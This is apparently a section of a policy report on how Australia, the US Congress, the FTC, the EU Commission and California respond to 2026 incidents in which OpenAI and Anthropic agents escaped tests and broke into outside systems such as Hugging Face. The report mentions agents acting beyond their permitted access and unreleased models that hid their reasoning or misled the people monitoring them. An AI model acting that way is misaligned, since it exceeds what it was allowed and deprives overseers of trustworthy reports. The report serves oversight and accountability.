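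### What Australia plans to require

Before issuing its final report, the committee sent a letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October recommending that independent experts be placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Australia could then withhold permission from companies that refused access, but this would only affect companies that want to train models there.

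The government had meanwhile ordered several of its own agencies to carry out a "rapid review". On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks AI incidents. Services Australia took part in the review, although its handling of OpenAI's email was an obvious subject for the review to examine. Without the findings, the public can't tell how critical the agencies were of themselves.

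One recommendation is only to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. But on the same day the government said it would create an AI safety regulator and introduce binding standards. These would require frontier companies operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The government also agreed to look at a new criminal offence. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* reports, citing The Guardian, that it would apply if a model did harm that its developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

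The committee's final report, which makes 46 recommendations, gives more detail on how the checks could work. Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems, far more than METR and Redwood had in their six days. A company that trains its models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Without such an arrangement, the rule would miss cases like the Medicare break-in, because the company does most of its development outside Australia.

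To encourage candour, the committee recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise companies for what they found. This protection would be particularly important if Australia also creates the new offence, because a company's own incident report might otherwise be the best evidence against it.

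None of this was law in early December. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

### Bills in Washington

American lawmakers also had proposals, some of which predated the break-ins. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026), the act would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy information about a system before deploying it, and the department would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control. Blumenthal says the act would also require independent audits. However, a requirement tied to deployment would fit the summer's cases poorly, because the model mainly responsible at OpenAI was one the company never planned to deploy.

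Another bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, but Rozen reported in August that it had not moved forward. President Trump had said a few days earlier that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced a bill that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. OpenAI asked Congress that month for mandatory national rules, including a duty to give written notice when a model gets around security controls.

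Hawley's preferred remedy is liability. At the September hearing, he argued that AI developers should pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Lawsuits would also help check companies' claims, because plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents through the courts. But this depends on a victim who is willing to sue, and Hugging Face had worked with OpenAI on the response to the break-in. The White House and much of Hawley's party prefer voluntary commitments instead. Blumenthal told the hearing that companies could stop being "morally bound" by the accord they had signed with Trump the day before.

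Congress appears not to have passed any of these bills by December. Any still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

In November, Axios published warnings from insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarizes the Axios report, which drew on more than two dozen sources and said some unreleased models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted new training to stop. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold a model back even if that hurt the company. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't check what they saw, but the claims matter to any investigator who plans to rely on a model's written reasoning.

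Senator Brian Schatz, who had led the 2024 letter to OpenAI, called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year. Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees, who could tell lawmakers which warnings their managers had received and which records to ask for. The companies had not volunteered this information. As a member of the minority, Casar could not summon the employees himself and needed a Republican chair to call the hearing.

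## The European Commission's power to demand security information

The European Commission can question an AI company without the approval of a parliamentary majority. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It sent its first formal questions three weeks later.

By then the Commission was already discussing the summer's break-ins with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its officials said so on 31 July, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But a company can decide what to disclose in informal talks, and the Commission wanted to know more about the companies' defences.

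### The August letters

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the letters to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is too late for the first letters because journalists were writing about them on 26 August.

The European Commission sent AI companies two sets of requests. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that one set, about security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Some later reports, such as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), mention only the total of more than 30, which makes the security inquiry look larger than it probably was.

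The Commission has not named the recipients of its security questions, which makes two statements by Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, hard to reconcile. She told Euractiv that not every developer had received the questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. In November she told Portuguese journalists that the request had gone to all the main AI companies, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

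Virkkunen said the main question was how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked about physical security, how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It asked about containment during tests only indirectly, through the question about an AI stealing the model. In April, Senators Grassley and Banks had asked nine companies similar questions about theft, but the companies did not have to answer.

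Each request must set a deadline, but neither the Commission nor the companies have published any deadlines. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48. On 9 November Virkkunen said that every company had answered.

The letters were less forceful than some headlines suggested. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", which EU officials distinguish from a request made by formal decision. Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a simple request about certain AI products, but that requests about the underlying models are legally binding. Euractiv agrees that companies must answer, but adds that a company risks a fine for not replying only after it has ignored the first request and received a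 second.

### Four duties, and a Code that turns them into paperwork

The Commission can only ask for information that helps it judge whether a company is obeying the Act. The main security duties are in Article 55, which applies to models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could do damage across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), includes chemical and nuclear incidents, hacking and loss of control.

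Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

These duties are broad. The last one requires "adequate" cybersecurity under the Act, which could mean stopping an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. The EU therefore published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, drafted by independent experts, which companies can use to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must show this some other way. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. In 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

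Under that chapter, a company should keep two main documents. One is a framework that explains how the company will assess risks, which risks it will accept and who is responsible. The other is a report on each model that justifies releasing it, which the company sends to the AI Office around the time of release. The table shows what officials can check in these documents and in incident reports. The last column is illustrative and doesn't come from the Code.

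| Duty in Article 55 | What a signatory writes down | What an official could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test methods and results, with any reports by outside evaluators | The evaluators' own records, or a repeat of the test |
| Assess and reduce risks | Which risks are acceptable, and why this model may be released | Internal messages about the release |
| Report serious incidents | What happened, when, what harm it did and what the company changed | Logs, and the records of whoever the model attacked |
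| Protect the model | Which attackers the defences should stop, and by what measures | Access lists, or the results of a break-in test |

Asking a company which attackers its defences should stop is especially useful, for the reasons behind RAND's security levels. Once the company has named the attackers in writing, an official can ask for the tests that support the claim.

The Code also defines "without undue delay" in days. For a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory should send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI had an internal record of the Australian Medicare break-in by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, 29 days later. Had the victim been a European agency and the breach counted as serious, the deadline would have been 17 August at the latest. An official needs only two dated documents, and no technical skill, to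 establish a delay like this.

The voluntary Seoul commitments of 2024 covered some of the same topics, but they did not name a body to check whether companies kept them. Signing the Code is also voluntary, but the duties it is based on are legally binding.

### From a request to a recall

The companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Companies have longer to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began, but not for models released in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed some rules on high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later but did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

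The first of these powers is the request for information, whose wording appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The Commission may ask a developer for the documents it has drawn up under the Act, or for "any additional information" the Commission needs to assess compliance. Before sending the request, the Commission may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and warn that the Commission can fine the developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

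A request under Article 91 can obtain existing records, as a subpoena from Congress can, but the article doesn't clearly let the Commission order a new experiment.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then test a model when the company's answers were insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

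How much an evaluation reveals depends on the testers' access. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission can request access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses, or through other technical means, including source code. An ordinary API would give testers the protected product, so they could attack its safeguards but not measure what the model does without them. "Other technical means" is broad enough for the Commission to demand a version with the classifiers off, which UK AISI gets by agreement, though a company might dispute that reading. The Commission had announced no such evaluation by early December.

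According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may also ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first of these measures oddly leaves out the security duties, which are in Article 55. It covers only Article 53, which deals mainly with documentation and copyright, and Article 54, which deals with appointing a representative in the EU. To demand better security, the Commission would therefore have to use the second measure, which requires an evaluation under Article 92 that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It could also go straight to restricting the model where this is "necessary and appropriate", but that would be a drastic response to a minor weakness such as a poor password policy.

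A company can avoid such an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. Under Article 93, the Commission can then make them binding and close the matter. For example, if OpenAI promised to monitor its agents in real time, the Commission could make that promise binding. The commitments that Anthropic made to the US government in June had no such legal backing.

A recall under Article 93 would also differ from the American order against Fable 5, which used an export-control law written for other purposes. European officials have a power designed for withdrawing a model, and the steps before a recall would normally produce a written record of the evidence. However, requests, consultations and tests can take months, and Article 93 has no procedure for responding quickly to a serious jailbreak.

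### What a fine could cost

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that has broken the rules, intentionally or through negligence. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If *T* is the turnover in euros, the maximum is

max(0.03 × *T*, 15,000,000).

The two amounts, 3% of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A small developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its annual turnover, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

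The maximum fine is based on last year's turnover, so it is less severe for a fast-growing company. If turnover has tripled since then, the maximum is only 1% of the current figure. For comparison, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July under another law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The same maximum fine applies to breaking the safety rules, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model, and ignoring a measure under Article 93. Lying to cover up a security failure is therefore a poor choice for a company, at least if it expects the Commission to find out, because a false answer adds a second offence that could cost as much as the first.

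### More questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

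These questions were much closer to what American lawmakers had been asking. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. This second problem limits what any request can achieve, because a company can answer honestly and still leave out incidents it hasn't found.

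Sources disagree about when the Commission asked the companies about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say it did so in October. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described an investigation of both companies. But the requests Virkkunen described that week, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, which are the subjects of the August letters. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports two requests to each company, which fits one in August and one in November. It says the replies arrived on 24 November, 18 days after the second request.

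Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could annoy the US government, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

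OpenAI and Anthropic could make a serious legal argument that the Act does not cover the summer's incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. This result is sensible, since a break-in harms the victim just as much whether or not the agent was on sale. It is less clear that the Act's text supports it, because the exemption depends on what the company was doing and when, and doesn't mention where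 the effects were felt.

The Commission has two other arguments. The first is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out, and a test with a live internet connection looks rather like that. This argument seems somewhat forced, because the companies hadn't meant to run such a test. The second, which seems better, is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

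The exemption protects OpenAI best for the internal research model it never intended to release. It is much weaker for tests on models that a company was already selling in Europe, which may include some of Anthropic's tests with Opus 4.7.

Timing could cause another dispute, because the Hugging Face break-in happened in July, before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules. The Commission would find it easier to punish an incomplete or misleading answer in November. Both companies sell general-purpose models in Europe and have to answer questions about their compliance, whatever a court decides about the tests.

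### Who checks the answers?

Three civil-society groups complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed the letter. According to Uuk, the signatories want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about evaluation results and how much computing power they use.

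The AI Office would need more technical staff for this. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and they have many companies to supervise. METR and Redwood needed three people to cover part of one incident at one company, and UK AISI spent five months on a single simulated network.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, helps the Commission, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. Etailment, citing the German site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. These would let its experts check a company's results instead of just reading them, but the Commission did not say which models it would test there.

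A staff of forty can't audit every developer's security, which is a good reason to choose a few checks carefully. Staff can compare the dates in incident reports, ask two evaluators whether a company described their access correctly, or test one doubtful claim. According to Newmoney, Virkkunen complained in October that competition leaves companies too little time to test their models. She could check this by asking each developer how many days its outside evaluators had with the final version.

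A harder problem is that a company can keep a model out of Europe. The Commission had no power to demand access in the spring, so it had to ask. In May, its spokesperson said that OpenAI had offered access to its new cyber model but that talks with Anthropic about Mythos had not reached that stage, KFGO reported. The Decoder described the EU as dependent on the two companies to give regulators access. Anthropic later offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe.

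Virkkunen said at the time that access would become mandatory in August where necessary. But the Commission's legal claim is much weaker if a company doesn't supply the model in the EU. Most companies will probably accept the rules for a popular chatbot because withholding it would be expensive, but withholding a hacking model with a few dozen users would cost very little. European defenders would then lose a useful tool, and the Commission would have little left to restrict. Someone who misused or stole the model elsewhere could still attack European networks.

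Companies can also object that their answers are sensitive. A full description of how a developer protects its weights would help someone steal them, and the Commission now holds such descriptions from several leading developers. The Act obliges officials and their experts to protect trade secrets and source code, but that duty won't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in. The Commission could reduce the danger by inspecting the most sensitive records at the company, without keeping copies.

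Outsiders also can't correct a false answer if only the Commission has read it. When OpenAI publicly described its agents' activities, researchers found websites that it had left out. Publishing the questions, the names of the companies that answered and a short conclusion would reveal little confidential information.

Employees can partly make up for the lack of outside readers. Mätzler says that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers, who may know, for example, that a monitoring system was off during a test or that a manager ignored a warning. With that information, the Commission could ask for a specific log or message and compare it with what the company had already told it.

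## The Federal Trade Commission and security claims made to customers

AI companies write launch posts mainly for customers, and a company that misleads them about a product's security may have broken US law, even without a federal statute on AI security. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices in most industries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and can act on a misleading security claim without showing that anyone has broken in.

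### What the FTC is investigating

On 30 September 2026, the day after six companies signed the White House accord, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies over possible risks to consumers, but declined to give details (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Much of the other information about the investigation comes from unnamed sources. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior FTC official told Reuters the investigation covered the whole industry and that the agency would demand information and testimony from companies and groups including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. METR doesn't sell AI models, but it helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so it may hold evidence that the FTC would otherwise have to get from OpenAI.

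Accounts differ on when the investigation began. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports that one official told the New York Post that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had launched it a few weeks earlier. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes a New York Times source who said the FTC took early steps before OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July. Both could be right if staff began informally and Ferguson approved a full investigation later. The Times source also said the FTC would examine whether companies had broken the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and would probably look at harm from rogue AI systems.

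On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is about 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. With these documents, an investigator could compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. The FTC has not said it is pursuing a case based on such a comparison.

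On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. FTC staff would normally question the witnesses, although CBS News described the testimony as being before Congress. As of 4 November the FTC had not named the executives, set a date or announced any action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). No case appears to have become public by early December.

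Anthropic published its plans to sell shares on the same day as the testimony demands. Its filing warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of the company's views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Curi thought the demands seemed to confirm the warning. But the spokesperson told her that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, so the demands are weak evidence that the FTC is singling Anthropic out. The agency's closeness to the White House is a better reason for concern, because Ferguson co-chairs the president's AI task force and so helps set policy for the companies he is investigating.

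### Investigations and studies

The FTC had sent compulsory questions to both companies before. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains in *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* that these studies aren't tied to a specific law-enforcement case.

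Companies must answer the FTC's questions in both a study and an investigation, but the FTC uses the answers differently. It conducts a study to understand a market, and often publishes a report. In an enforcement investigation, it examines whether particular companies broke the law, and may reach a settlement, file a complaint or take no action. The 2026 demands are part of an investigation, so the public may learn very little about the answers unless the FTC brings a case.

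### When a claim is deceptive

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Who counts as a reasonable consumer depends on the claim's audience. If a company aims a claim at security professionals, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A bank's security team would know that "no universal jailbreak" leaves room for narrow ones, but someone who downloads a chatbot might not.

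A second FTC policy, from 1984, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If a company says that tests support its claim, it needs the tests it describes. The FTC can therefore challenge a claim by showing that the company lacked the evidence it said it had, without proving that a safeguard is weak.

| Statement | What could prove it misleading | Documents to request |
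|---|---|---|
| "Strong safeguards" | Staff knew that the safeguards were missing or routinely failed | Internal assessments, failed tests, warnings to managers |
| "No universal jailbreak found in testing" | A tester had found one before the company made the claim | Testers' reports, bug bounty submissions, the company's definition |
| "Blocks over 99% of attempts" | The company's results were lower, or it counted them selectively | The prompts tested, all results, the classifier version |

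"Strong safeguards" is the hardest of these claims to challenge, because the FTC generally doesn't pursue vague praise that no reasonable buyer would take literally, and AI developers have no agreed standard for "strong". The claim becomes easier to check when a company attributes it to someone else. In June, Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". An investigator could ask CAISI whether its researchers had agreed, without having to decide how strong the safeguards were.

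The claim about universal jailbreaks is about the past, so a jailbreak found after publication doesn't make it false. Repeating the claim unchanged after the company learns of the jailbreak could still mislead people. Whether the claim is false or misleading also depends on how the company defines "universal". The claim could mislead by omission if the company left out that testers had little time or were close to success. That argument would be harder to make against Anthropic, which disclosed UK AISI's progress when it launched Fable 5.

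A stated blocking rate is the easiest security claim to test. If investigators tried the same technique 100 times and it worked twice, the result would not refute a claimed rate of 99%, because chance could easily explain the difference. But if it worked 25 times in 1,000 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the blocking rate would be about 96.3–98.3%, which excludes 99%. Investigators would need to test the version of the classifier that the company had described, because a later update could change the result. They would also have to check whether the advertisement made clear that the rate applied to only one technique.

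A less obvious problem for a case about jailbreaks is materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a company can dispute this. Someone who uses Claude to write code may not care whether a stranger can jailbreak it, because the likely victims are other people. Businesses that build the model into their own products have more reason to care. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety. It would be awkward for the company to argue that these customers ignore its claims about safeguards.

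The summer's break-ins fit the ban on unfair practices better than the ban on deceptive ones. Hugging Face's main complaint would be that OpenAI's agents attacked it, whatever OpenAI had told its customers. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Ferguson has argued that people who instruct a tool are responsible for what it does. But the FTC would have to show an injury to consumers, which could be hard if an agent had only read public files.

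### Zoom's encryption

The FTC has already used the deception test against technology companies that overstated their security. Its 2020 complaint against Zoom concerned the company's claim that it protected video meetings with end-to-end encryption. With this kind of encryption, only the participants hold the keys, so the company carrying the call can't decrypt it. The FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have let it access customers' meetings.

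The FTC also alleged that Zoom had advertised 256-bit encryption but used a weaker form, and that it had told customers it encrypted recordings as soon as a meeting ended but stored some unencrypted for up to 60 days. Because these were precise claims about how the product worked, investigators could use technical records to check who held the keys or how long a recording stayed unencrypted, without having to judge Zoom's overall security.

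Zoom settled, and the FTC made the order final in 2021. The order bars Zoom from misrepresenting its security and requires a full security programme, which an outside assessor must review every two years for 20 years. The assessor can't rely mainly on assurances from Zoom's managers. Zoom paid no fine. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the settlement gave nothing to the customers who had relied on Zoom's claims.

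### GoDaddy's "reasonable" security

In January 2025 the FTC alleged that GoDaddy, a web hosting company, had misled customers with broader claims that it used reasonable security measures. According to the complaint, GoDaddy had failed to keep track of its equipment and software, install updates properly, monitor for security threats or separate its hosting service from less secure systems. Attackers broke in several times between 2019 and 2022.

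The FTC could challenge a word as vague as "reasonable" because GoDaddy allegedly lacked several basic protections that security professionals expect. The break-ins helped the case but would not have been enough on their own, since a company with good defences can still be hacked. GoDaddy also settled, and the final order, issued in May 2025, forbids misleading security claims and requires a security programme with an outside assessment at the start and every two years after that.

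Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true. Still, they suggest which claims about AI would be easiest to challenge. If a company told customers that a test environment had no internet connection when it had one, the case would resemble the one against Zoom. A case about a claim of "strong safeguards" would be harder than the one against GoDaddy, because experts agree much less about the basic protections a model needs than about those a web host needs.

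The repeated assessments are probably the most useful part of these orders for checking security claims. Zoom and GoDaddy hire and pay their assessors, as AI companies will under the White House accord, but the FTC must approve the assessors and can obtain their assessments. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an order. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle allegations that it had violated an earlier FTC order about privacy and security.

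### Statements to investors

Investors also rely on security claims. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anyone who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the company's registration filing, generally without proving that Anthropic intended to deceive. For most later statements, an investor must show that the company deceived people deliberately or was extremely reckless.

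Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks. One is that the company would suffer if its "model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent" misuse. Some US courts have allowed lawsuits against companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. If a serious failure had already occurred, Anthropic would therefore be safer disclosing it than warning only that one might occur.

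On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that the company's systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is about future conduct, and Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough. To challenge it, an investor would probably need internal messages showing that managers never meant to keep the promise, or that they released a model they believed was unsafe.

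A security statement written for customers can also lead to a securities case. In 2023 the SEC, the US financial regulator, sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach US government agencies. The lawsuit was partly about a security statement on the company's website. In 2024 a judge allowed fraud claims based on the statement's specific assertions about passwords and access controls, but dismissed claims based on more general praise of the company's security in blog posts and press releases. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial.

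### A reason to say less

The SolarWinds ruling shows a drawback of punishing false claims. A company that publishes a blocking rate gives investigators a specific claim to disprove, while a rival that praises its "strong safeguards" takes much less risk. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to remove the figures that outside experts find most useful. Demands for documents could also discourage staff from writing down their doubts, or make companies less willing to invite outside evaluators such as METR.

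The law still allows companies to make specific claims. A developer could say that its classifier had blocked 1,985 of 2,000 attempts with one named technique, and add that other techniques might get past it more often. If the records support this claim, it is safer than saying only "over 99%", and business customers may demand that much detail anyway.

But the FTC can do much less when a company says nothing about its safeguards, although leaving out a fact can be deceptive if it makes the rest of a statement misleading. Some US states have responded by requiring frontier developers to publish safety information and banning false statements in it.

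## State laws that make developers publish, report and submit to audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy for dangerous abilities. Fortune (2026) noted that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated high until it has put safeguards in place.

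Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework calls for protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project's complaint was that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the extra protections only when a model has a high cyber rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's system card. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for this and relies on substitutes.

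Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, answered that the documents didn't seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for working autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release.

If a high cyber rating alone triggers the protections, OpenAI's announcement is nearly enough to prove a violation, but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached the threshold and was treating it as high anyway. If the protections require both a high rating and autonomy, the state would also have to prove that the model was autonomous. It would have to use tests that OpenAI chose, and nobody measures autonomy well.

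The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no action over this release appears to have become public since. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again asking whether OpenAI had the same protections in place. The break-in showed what later models could do on their own, but it is weak evidence about the model OpenAI released in February.

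Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked only embarrassment. A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a policy, and failing to follow it is itself a violation. The law excuses some false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse failing to follow the policy on those grounds. An honest misreading of the policy might therefore not protect OpenAI from liability, though it could reduce the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity.

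But the company also writes the policy, so OpenAI could lawfully have changed the disputed sentence before the release, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. And if unclear wording makes a violation hard to prove, other companies have a reason to write unclearly. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

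### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (reproduced by AGORA, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

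California requires a large developer's framework to address ten subjects. They include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of using its own models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The state therefore had a rule about agents evading oversight before the summer of 2026, but the law only requires a company to describe its approach and sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects.

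When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which would be a clear violation today if the model was above the computing threshold. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

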